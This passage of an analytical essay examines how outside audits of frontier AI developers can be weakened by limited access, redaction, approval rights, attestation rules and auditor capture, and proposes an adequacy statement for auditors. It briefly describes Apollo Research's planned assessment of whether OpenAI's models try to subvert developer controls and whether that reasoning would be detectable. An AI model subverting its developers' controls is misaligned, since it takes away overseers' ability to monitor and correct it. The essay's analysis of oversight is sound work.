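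Holznagel's judgements are those of one careful reader, and he took most of his examples from Facebook and YouTube. Pecher, Srba and colleagues (2026) studied selected reports on the platforms' algorithms and note that little is known about how well these audits establish compliance. But the gaps themselves are not in dispute, because the auditors described them in their own reports.

### What silence costs the reader

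A clean report is much stronger evidence of good security after a thorough audit than after a weak one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the difference.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 developers have a serious security flaw. A strong audit would find the flaw 90% of the time, and a weak one, with four days and no access to the test servers, would find it 20% of the time. If all 1,000 developers had strong audits, the auditors would catch 270 flaws and give 730 clean reports, 30 of them (about 4%) to developers with a flaw. If all 1,000 had weak audits, the auditors would catch only 60 flaws and give 940 clean reports, 240 of them (about 26%) to developers with a flaw.

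If a reader isn't told which kind of audit took place and thinks the two equally likely, a clean report leaves about a 16% chance that the developer is flawed. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 with each kind of audit, 835 would receive clean reports, and 135 of those would be flawed.

As a formula, with p for the chance of a flaw before the audit and d for the chance that the audit would find it:

P(flaw, given a clean report) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

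For the uninformed reader, d is the average of 90% and 20%, or 55%.

The calculation assumes that auditors report every flaw they find and never report one that doesn't exist. It also assumes that weak audits are no more common among flawed developers than among sound ones. The result is not very sensitive to false alarms. If auditors wrongly reported a flaw at one sound developer in ten, the three figures would rise to about 5%, 28% and 18%. The starting figure of 30% matters more, and nobody has measured the true one:

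| Chance of a flaw before the audit | After a clean report from a strong audit | After a clean report from a weak audit | If the reader isn't told which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| 30% | 4% | 26% | 16% |
| 50% | 9% | 44% | 31% |

Using the figures in the middle row, a hospital that will use a model only if the chance of a serious flaw is below 10% would accept the developer with the strong audit and reject the one with the weak audit, provided the reports describe the audits. If neither report does, the hospital would reject both, and the well-audited developer would lose a customer it deserved. An insurer that tolerates up to 20% would accept both, unaware that the chance is 26% for the developer with the weak audit.

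Silence may also be a warning. Developers with strong audits have a reason to say so, so reports that leave it out tend to follow weak audits. If three-quarters of the silent reports followed weak audits, the reader's figure would be about 21% instead of 16%. A reader who knows this can adjust for it, but most readers of a press release probably won't.

Auditors can't state their detection rate exactly, but they can publish facts that let readers estimate part of it. In the earlier example of 400 permissions with four faulty ones, checking 40 at random gave a 34% chance of finding a fault, and checking 210 gave 95%. If that were the only kind of serious flaw, the risk remaining after a clean report would be about 22% with the smaller sample and 2% with the larger. If the auditor writes only that they "reviewed access permissions", readers can't tell which of these audits took place.

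### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a shorter way to tell readers how strong an audit was. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from 1 to 4, and the auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What it takes on trust | How feasible Brundage and colleagues considered it in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mostly about one particular system | Much of what the company tells it | The best of current practice, and a starting point for all frontier AI |
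| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a broader look at risks across the company | Less of what the company tells it | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Authority to examine any system, process or decision | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Also tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Nothing that would let the company deceive it on an important matter | Not yet feasible |

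For the example claim, an auditor working at AAL-1 could confirm that the main weight store behaves as the developer describes, but would have little chance of finding the test servers, because the developer left them out of its description. The claim concerns the whole company, so an auditor should be reluctant to accept it from an audit below AAL-2.

The level describes the strength of the audit, and the opinion gives the auditor's conclusion about the developer. An adverse opinion can be entirely convincing even at AAL-1, since one working route disproves the claim. An unqualified opinion at AAL-1 deserves more caution, and a developer that advertises it without the level omits information readers need to judge it.

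A single grade also hides differences within one audit. An auditor may have seen everything about the main store and almost nothing about the test servers. A developer might commission an AAL-2 audit and then refuse so many requests that the auditor ends up with AAL-1 evidence. The report should give the level the auditor reached, even if the contract specified a different one, and the number of hours the auditors worked.

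### A model adequacy statement

In an adequacy statement, the auditors report whether they had enough access and time to support their opinion, and what was missing. The statement below is for the example audit, in which three auditors had 40 working days. In this variant, the developer has denied them access to the test servers' settings. All the figures are invented.

> The developer engaged us to audit its claim that no single employee can copy its model weights out of its systems. We do not express an opinion on this claim. One employee may be able to copy the weights from servers that we could not examine fully.

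| What we requested | What we received | Delay or refusal, and the developer's reason | What we did instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inventory of all copies of the weights | An inventory, on day 3 | None | We searched the developer's storage and found full copies on test servers that the inventory omitted |
| Working accounts by day 5 | Working accounts on day 9 | Four days late, because of a backlog in background checks | Nothing useful was possible |
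| Staff permissions for every location that holds weights | All of them | None | Not needed |
| Twelve months of searchable logs for the main store | All twelve months | None | Not needed |
| Network settings of the test servers | Nothing | Refused, because the settings would reveal the developer's defences | We offered to read them on site without taking notes, and the developer refused |
| Live tests with a harmless file | Permission to test the main store only | Refused for the test servers, because of a risk to a training run | We offered to wait for the run to finish, and the developer gave no date |
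| A private interview with the engineer who runs the test servers | An interview with his manager, on day 30 | Refused, because the engineer was busy | The manager did not know who could open outside connections |

> We planned 960 hours of work and did 864. We lost the other 96 waiting for accounts, and the developer declined to extend the audit. We spent 410 hours on the main store, 190 on looking for other copies, 84 on the test servers, and 180 on checking the developer's replies and writing this report.

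| Question | Was access sufficient? | Was time sufficient? | Our conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one employee copy the weights out of the main store? | Yes | Yes | No. Our tests failed, and we found no permission that would allow it |
| Did we find every full copy of the weights? | Yes | No. We did not search the backup archive | There may be others |
| Can one employee copy the weights out of the test servers? | No | No | We don't know. One engineer can read full copies there without approval |

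> In our judgement, our access and time were sufficient for our conclusion about the main store and insufficient for an opinion on the developer's claim. To decide the claim, we would need the three items that the developer refused and about 180 more hours. Our conclusion about the main store lapses if the developer changes who can read the weights there or how they can leave. We attach our contract and the developer's reply.
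>
> Signed by the lead auditor, with the date

The opening follows a convention from ISA 705, under which an auditor who disclaims an opinion says that it was engaged to audit the accounts, rather than that it audited them. This wording makes it harder for a developer to announce that independent auditors "have audited" its security.

The statement records the developer's reasons because some refusals are justified. A reader may sympathise with the developer's worry about the training run, but will also see that the auditors offered to wait. The column on alternatives also stops the auditors from blaming a refusal for a gap they could have filled by other means.

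Hours for each question are more informative than a total. The total of 864 hides the fact that the auditors spent fewer than a tenth of those hours on the servers where the problem was. Separate columns for access and time show which of the two was inadequate. The auditors needed only more days for the backup archive, but without more access, even a year would not have been enough to learn how the test servers connect to the internet.

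The signed judgement is the hardest part to write and the most useful. Without it, the auditors could publish every fact in the tables and still leave readers to work out how much a missing interview matters, which most readers can't do. The figure of 180 hours also makes the judgement easier to challenge, because the developer can supply what is missing and see whether the auditors then reach an opinion.

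The auditors can't report a gap on the form if they don't know about it. If they had accepted the developer's inventory and never searched for other copies, they would have listed no refusals and declared their access sufficient. Their statement therefore describes how they searched, so that another expert can judge whether they searched hard enough.

### Will the statements become boilerplate?

The DSA reports give good reason to expect it. In its report on YouTube, EY notes in a passage on the audit's "inherent limitations" that algorithms may be biased or fail to work as intended, and declines to give any assurance on how YouTube designs, operates or monitors its algorithms. Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other reports, in KPMG's on TikTok and in Deloitte's on LinkedIn. The possibility that an algorithm doesn't work as intended is, if anything, a reason to test it.

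These passages concern algorithms in general, so they would fit another company's report almost unchanged. A sentence such as "the developer refused us the network settings of the test servers on day 19" could only describe one audit. As a rough test, a regulator can send back any limitation that would fit equally well in a report on a different company.

Specific fields won't solve the problem completely. After a few years, auditors may write "sufficient" in every row from habit. Comparing reports would help. If one auditor spends 400 hours on a weight store and another declares 30 hours sufficient for a similar one, someone can ask the second auditor why. The failure of the vaguer duty gives some reason to hope that a form like this will resist boilerplate, but nobody has yet tried one in AI security audits.

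### Will auditors hedge to avoid liability?

An auditor may be sued for accepting a claim that turns out to be false, but rarely for disclaiming. A duty to describe every limitation could give a nervous auditor many excuses to disclaim. The gaps in the DSA reports seem to reflect the firms' caution, although EY gave the investigation as its reason and nobody has shown that it feared being sued.

Too many disclaimers would harm readers by making each one less informative. Suppose that developers with a serious flaw obstruct the auditor 40% of the time, sound developers do so 10% of the time, and auditors disclaim only when obstructed. If 30% of developers have a serious flaw, then by Bayes' rule a disclaimer raises the reader's estimate that a developer is flawed from 30% to about 63%. If auditors disclaimed for every developer, the estimate would stay at 30%.

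AI audits should adopt two rules that financial auditing uses to limit hedging. An auditor can't disclaim an opinion when it has found a material error, and it can't treat a refusal to provide evidence as a limitation when other evidence would do. It also helps if the auditor states what it would need to reach an opinion, because it then can't justify withholding one if it is offered everything on that list.

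A developer that pays for an audit doesn't want a disclaimer, so commercial pressure discourages the auditor from including one. AI auditors have few clients, each of them valuable, so that pressure may well outweigh the fear of a lawsuit. A precise statement about access and time could also protect an honest auditor in court by showing what the auditor told readers not to rely on, though it's unknown how judges would treat one.

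### Will a published gap guide attackers?

The complete model statement would help a thief, who could learn from it that full copies of the weights sit on test servers, that one engineer can read them without approval, and that the developer's own inventory omits them. The developer would be right to object if the auditor published it online.

But outside readers don't need those details. In the public version, the auditors could say that they were unable to examine one location holding full copies of the weights, that the developer refused three requests concerning it, and that they therefore give no opinion on the claim. The public version could still include the hours and the signed judgement. Brundage and colleagues recommend summarised or redacted reports for the public and full ones for the board, executives and in some cases regulators. The DSA works similarly. Holznagel points out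 that its protection for confidential information justifies removing passages from the published report, but not skipping the audit work.

An attacker would still learn from the shorter version that this developer may have a weakness worth looking for. Someone comparing the reports from two successive years might also work out which part of the company the auditors had failed to reach. The developer can reduce these risks by giving the auditors access and fixing what they find. If a known fault will take a month to repair, the auditor could withhold its description for that month, provided the opinion still appears on time.

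The people best placed to exploit the gap would learn the least from reading about it. The example claim is about employees, and the engineer who runs the test servers already knows he can read the weights there. Leaving the gap out of the report would hide it mainly from customers and insurers, and from other staff who might have told the auditors about it.

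## Who decides what the public may read

An adequacy statement helps outside readers only if it reaches them intact. That depends largely on the contract, which the auditor and the firm sign before anyone knows what the auditor will find. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements with outside assessors that handle this differently.

### Four powers over a report

A firm may have the power to approve a report before publication, redact it, correct its facts, and control what the auditor may repeat from conversations with staff.

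A firm with a right of approval can block publication of the whole report. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a standard confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Readers still can't tell whether the review changed the text.

The firm can use the power to block a bad report or to bargain over its wording. Suppose 100 developers have strong audits, 30 of them have a serious flaw, and the auditors find 27 of the flaws. What readers see depends on what those 27 developers do:

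| What the 27 developers do | Unfavourable reports published | Clean reports published | Share of clean reports that concern a flawed developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All publish | 27 | 73 | 4% |
| 18 block their reports | 9 | 73 | 4% |
| 9 get the finding softened until the report reads as clean | 18 | 82 | 15% |

Blocking unfavourable reports makes the industry look safer than it is, because only 11% of published reports are unfavourable, compared with 27% if none were blocked. A customer can still trust each clean report as much as before. Softening makes clean reports less reliable and is harder to detect. An auditor who knows that the firm can block the report also has a reason to soften it without being asked.

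A right of approval puts the adequacy statement at particular risk. The example developer could approve a favourable conclusion about its main weight store and object only to the page that lists the requests it refused.

Redaction is narrower, but a badly drafted clause can do as much harm. If the contract lets the developer redact anything non-public, the developer can remove nearly every row of the statement, including its refusal to allow a live test on the test servers and the 84 hours the auditors spent on those servers. The contract should therefore protect a few facts from redaction: that the developer refused a request, which conclusion the refusal affected, and whether the auditors judged their access and time sufficient. The developer could still redact details that would be useful to a thief.

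A firm should be able to correct facts, because auditors make mistakes, but it can be hard to decide what counts as a fact. The example developer might say that it never refused the live test and only asked the auditors to wait for a training run to finish. The auditors would answer that it gave no date. If the developer wins this argument, the auditors change "refused" to "postponed" and the reader learns much less. The auditors should decide the final wording, and the developer can give its version in a reply attached to the report.

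A firm's power to stop auditors from publishing what its staff tell them is the easiest to overlook. The firm could let the auditors interview the engineer who runs the test servers, then forbid them to publish what he said. The adequacy statement would truthfully record the interview, and a reader would assume that the auditors could use what they learned. The statement therefore needs to list both the evidence the auditors received and the evidence they could publish.

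### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

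The two sides also discussed ways to prevent leaks. Under one proposal, the developer's employees would observe the embedded teams at work. Another would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a competitor at the same time. Observation would be a serious problem for a security auditor, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a workaround while a colleague from another department takes notes.

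Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

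The people who described the talks were unnamed, so readers can't judge their motives. But Anthropic conceded in its reply that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. METR had disclosed OpenAI's right of approval four months earlier.

On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms, which Reuters summarised as private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about limits on access and redactions. Timely publication matters because a firm that can't veto a report may still be able to delay it. If the example developer took five months to review the draft, it could fix the test servers and then describe the auditors' findings as out of date.

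### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and broad access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

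These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. Reuters reported that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards.

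A probationary tier is reasonable for access, since Anthropic can't know in advance how well a new evaluator protects secrets. It is harder to justify for publication, because an evaluator that hopes to move up has a reason to make its first report agreeable to Anthropic, which decides on promotions. Anthropic could keep access narrow but give up its right to approve what is published, because redaction would protect its secrets.

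News reports differ on what Anthropic withholds from METR. CNA said Anthropic could redact customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture from METR's reports. The later Reuters version said customer data, privileged information and architecture were off limits to METR. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* said both restrictions applied to the same categories. The difference matters for an adequacy statement because METR can still say whether a document it has read supports the conclusion, even if Anthropic redacts it from the report, but has a scope limitation to report if it never sees the document.

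A security auditor could do without the model's architecture, but would find it harder to do without legally privileged information. Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a security breach, which may make the report privileged. Even an auditor with access like an employee's could then be unable to read the best account of how somebody stole a set of weights.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR said its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

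### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce each a defined subject, and what each receives depends on its subject. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

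Apollo's terms are the most detailed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports and list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

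OpenAI can also limit what Apollo sees for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. These reasons are broad enough to cover almost any refusal. Apollo's promise to list unanswered questions matters because the list would be the main way for readers to learn that OpenAI had used one of these reasons.

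METR has the most freedom of the four to choose what to examine. It plans to study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a training process that rewards a model for successful actions. Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. At the time of the announcement, there was only a preliminary agreement for METR to also assess OpenAI's monitoring.

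Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. It will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, and will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable for safety, but readers shouldn't treat Goodfire's publications as an audit opinion.

The table below lists the terms reported for the two companies. For Goodfire, METR and Transluce, the last column gives OpenAI's general rule, as described in an NPR story that Boise State Public Radio republished.

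| Agreement | Access | Duration | Choice of questions | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | What a narrow investigation needs | No period reported | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | No period reported | No details reported | No approval needed | Yes, and evaluators may challenge it publicly |
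| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Similar to that of the risk assessment teams, with three subjects excluded | No end date reported | METR, on risks, incidents and practices | No approval needed | Narrow categories, and METR may challenge it publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, data, records and pre-approved staff | Four months | Four agreed claims | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not for being unfavourable |
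| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internals of models in training | No period reported | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | As the work progresses | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | No period reported | METR, within that run | After redaction | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, according to Transluce's announcement | What those tests miss | After redaction | Confidential information |

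The two METR agreements differ most in the last column. Anthropic limits its redactions to a few categories, so METR can object to any that fall outside them. The other agreement's term, "confidential information", could describe most of what an assessor sees inside a company. However, the advantage of Anthropic's wording depends on how complete the list is, and CNA introduced the categories with "such as", so there may be others.

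### The attestation rule

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms in writing that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees misremember, speculate and repeat gossip, and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for an employee's casual remark. A careful auditor would look for confirmation anyway. An attestation can also improve the evidence, because a company that signs a false statement takes a greater risk than an employee who makes a mistake in conversation.

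But the rule gives the firm a say over the evidence that documents are least likely to contain. Suppose the engineer at the example developer tells the auditors that he once opened an outside connection and deleted the record of it. If the developer has also refused a live test, the auditors can't independently show that the route works, so they need the developer's attestation to publish what he said.

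Only one engineer runs the test servers, so if the auditors ask the developer to attest that "an engineer can delete the connection records", the developer will know who talked. Staff who understand this will say less. The auditors could reduce the risk by asking the developer to attest to a list of facts about its servers at once, including some they already have from documents.

A refusal is also hard to interpret, because the developer's managers may decline to sign a statement that is false, that is embarrassing, or that they can't verify. The adequacy statement should give the number of attestations requested and declined, the conclusion each affected, and the developer's reason for declining. A reader who sees that the developer declined four out of five, all about the test servers, will learn something even without reading what the engineer said.

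OpenAI also controls which conversations take place. If an employee who is not on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors have to bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio. This would discourage employees who know of a problem in a part of the company the assessors hadn't thought to examine, and an open-ended investigation needs to hear from them.

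### The companies' reasons

Anthropic and OpenAI fear that embedded staff will take trade secrets to competitors, and both companies hope to go public at very high valuations. Leaks are a realistic risk. METR announced in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

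Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a different reason for redactions after METR published a report on 5 November about how quickly AI was speeding up the company's research. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would be commercially harmful and show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

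METR produced this report under an arrangement that predates the embedded programme. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, and that the redactions limited how it could present its more detailed estimates. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk".

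McCandlish makes a strong argument for hiding the causes of the speed-up, but hiding them leaves readers with METR's conclusion and without some of the main evidence for it. METR did say plainly that this evidence was missing. A second expert, under the same confidentiality terms, could read the full version and report whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic would give up little secrecy, though there would be one more person who might leak.

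OpenAI says it is starting small because embedded evaluation has no standards yet. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Anthropic made a similar argument about evaluators it doesn't know. Both arguments justify caution in 2026 but will weaken with each completed assessment. A firm that relies on them should say when it will review the restrictions.

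### The critics' case

Many of OpenAI's critics compare the November agreements with the September promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and was later one of three safety employees the company dismissed. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the access of an employee "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's statement an overpromise that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back.

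Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had cited protection against blind spots as a reason for outside assessments. Restricting conversations with staff makes the assessments less useful for that purpose.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made a broader criticism that applies to both companies. Without standards, she told Reuters, developers control the access that evaluators depend on and so have leverage over what evaluators report. Evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". On this view, an evaluator who is promised complete editorial freedom may still worry about getting another contract.

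Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome OpenAI's agreements because the company made them voluntarily and chose credible partners. He also thinks they fall short of Altman's promise, though they plausibly satisfy the White House Accord. Both judgements seem right. A narrow assessment can still support a narrow conclusion if the task is clear and the assessor may list what it couldn't answer. The critics have a stronger case against calling this employee-like access, because readers would then expect the assessors to hear what employees hear.

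Anthropic's terms for METR are better than OpenAI's on most of these points, but as of mid-October METR was the only evaluator that had them. The terms also remain untested until METR publishes something that Anthropic would have preferred to block.

### What METR has disclosed about its own limits

METR first evaluated GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, under confidentiality agreements. It later told people not to regard this work as an audit of either model. It described the evaluations as research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve, and said it had not provided meaningful oversight.

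By October 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR was receiving internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see. This is a useful habit for security auditors because it lets readers separate the findings anyone can check from those that depend on trust in the auditor.

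METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critical review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out supporting evidence. Anthropic had asked for no comment on specific redactions, but the section METR reviewed, on automated research, relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR had seen some of that evidence through other projects.

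METR published its criticism even though Anthropic had given it private information. But METR was judging the argument in a document, and criticism of an argument threatens a firm less than a finding that an engineer can steal its flagship model.

The *Frontier Risk Report* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month in February and March 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. The companies had no right to approve that version, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

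But the companies had other ways to influence the result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any of them could leave silently before approving its information for release. Leaving this way works much like a right to block publication, because readers can't distinguish a company that left from one that never took part. The four named companies stayed, but each knew it could leave unnoticed.

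METR also says it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says it stands by its conclusions. In the redaction statement at the top of the report, METR says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions. Further down, it says they did remove supporting detail that it considered interesting but not important enough to mention individually.

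The statement is therefore useful, but it gives the auditor's opinion of the redactions and little information about their extent. An auditor could also report how many passages the firm removed and from which sections, without revealing any secrets.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. METR gives the agreed dates as 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the single week Fortune (2026) reported. Nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed, though, were from 7 July or later. OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information.

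OpenAI used that right to limit quotation from the agents' written reasoning. METR's private report included more than 100 direct excerpts, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased others and marked these with curly brackets so that readers can tell an agent's words from METR's. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented. It disclosed these changes, but they went beyond correcting facts, and readers can't see the earlier version.

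The timetable shows that auditors can get more time and data by recording gaps in what they were given. OpenAI invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. After they asked how it had assembled the data, they returned for two days in early August. In their second private report, they noted that the transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days and supplied a fuller set. If the investigators had treated the first batch as sufficient, they would have published a weaker report, perhaps without ever realizing it.

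METR took no payment for the work but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. METR's *Featured Research* describes the same general policy of taking no compensation for risk assessments but accepting access and credits from developers. The credits are small compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR says it raised in the six months to August 2026. METR depends on developers more for access, which donors cannot supply, than for credits. It acknowledges that it knew its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its decisions on drafting, editing and redaction.

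These admissions show that an evaluator may not have full editorial freedom even when the audited firm has no veto. But it would be unfair to trust METR less than an evaluator who worked under the same terms and didn't disclose them.

### Questions to ask of any report

If a report doesn't answer one of these questions, a reader can ask the auditor. Until the auditor replies, it is safer to assume the less favourable answer.

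1. **Could the firm have stopped this report, or left without anyone knowing?** If so, the reader should look for other developers' reports on the same subject and ask which companies are missing.

2. **Who chose the questions and the dates?** A firm that limits the auditors to its primary weight store can get a favourable answer and leave its public claim untested.

3. **Did the auditors examine the version that people rely on?** The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify that the final safeguards worked, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed them. A customer who knows this can see that the institute's work doesn't settle the question.

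4. **What did the auditors ask for and not receive?** "We had extensive access" doesn't answer this. A useful answer names the request, the reason for the refusal and the conclusion it affected.

5. **How much did the firm remove, and could the auditors object in public?** It is worth checking who wrote the sentence about redactions. A firm's assurance that it removed only sensitive details is much weaker than the auditors' own judgement that nothing important is missing.

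6. **Which conclusions depend on evidence that outsiders can't see?** Some will in any good security audit. The reader can ask whether anyone besides the auditors and the firm has examined that evidence.

7. **Whom did the auditors speak to, and what could they repeat?** The answer should cover who selected the employees, whether anyone from the firm was present, and how many attestations the firm declined.

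8. **What changed after the firm read the draft?** Corrected dates and figures are routine. If the firm also commented on tone or emphasis, the reader should give more weight to the tables of requests, hours and tests than to the summary, because a friendly edit can alter a summary without making any sentence in it false.

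## How a firm undermines an audit that meets the rules

Even if a contract gives an auditor wide access, enough time and the right to publish, the auditor may go easy on the firm. The developer in the running example could obey every rule in Illinois and California and still get a favourable report on a false claim.

### Capture, bribery and incompetence

Suppose the auditor wrongly accepts the example developer's claim that no single employee can copy the model weights out. A bribed auditor knows that a script copies the weights to test servers controlled by one engineer, and signs anyway. An incompetent auditor never finds the script. A captured auditor finds the script and learns who controls the servers, but decides that the arrangement is temporary and belongs in a private letter to management. Each of those two judgements has some merit, and no rule forbids them.

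Bribery, incompetence and capture leave different evidence. Investigators can look for the payment behind a bribe. An incompetent auditor makes mistakes in both directions and will sometimes accuse a firm wrongly, while a captured auditor's mistakes nearly all favour the firm. Someone with the working papers could therefore count how many close calls favoured the firm. If an even-handed auditor made ten calls that could each go either way, all ten would favour the firm in only about one audit in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰). But such a run proves little if the calls weren't independent, or if the firm deserved the favourable calls.

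People who rely on audits sometimes have to act without knowing why an audit failed. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, stopped accepting audits from the Hong Kong office of the accounting firm EY. That office had audited WoSign, a certificate authority (a company that vouches for the identity of websites), and had missed several problems that others later found. Mozilla could do this without proving whether the auditors had been careless or too friendly with WoSign.

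### Why auditors come to favour the firm

Payment is the most familiar cause. Illinois forbids a fee that depends on the result, but the rule doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor next year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from the example developer and thinks an adverse opinion would cut its chance of being rehired from 90% to 40%. Even with this year's fee fixed, that opinion would cost the auditor $1 million in expected income next year.

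Some supporters of private auditors share this worry. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the nonprofit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour with the labs. Anthropic is paying directly for the staff that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will embed there. It defended this arrangement as urgent and said that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

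An unpaid evaluator such as METR still depends on the developer for access. Evaluators told California legislator Bauer-Kahan that they had to be careful, and she asked what they were avoiding saying to keep that access, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

The developer may also be the auditor's next employer. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia et al., 2016) found that credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated had given those companies inflated ratings before they moved. AI security has few specialists, and a handful of developers can pay them far more than a nonprofit can. A developer can also try to buy the auditor. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, which later became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could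 do more good on its own. But an assessor that knows its client might make such an offer has another reason to stay on good terms with that client.

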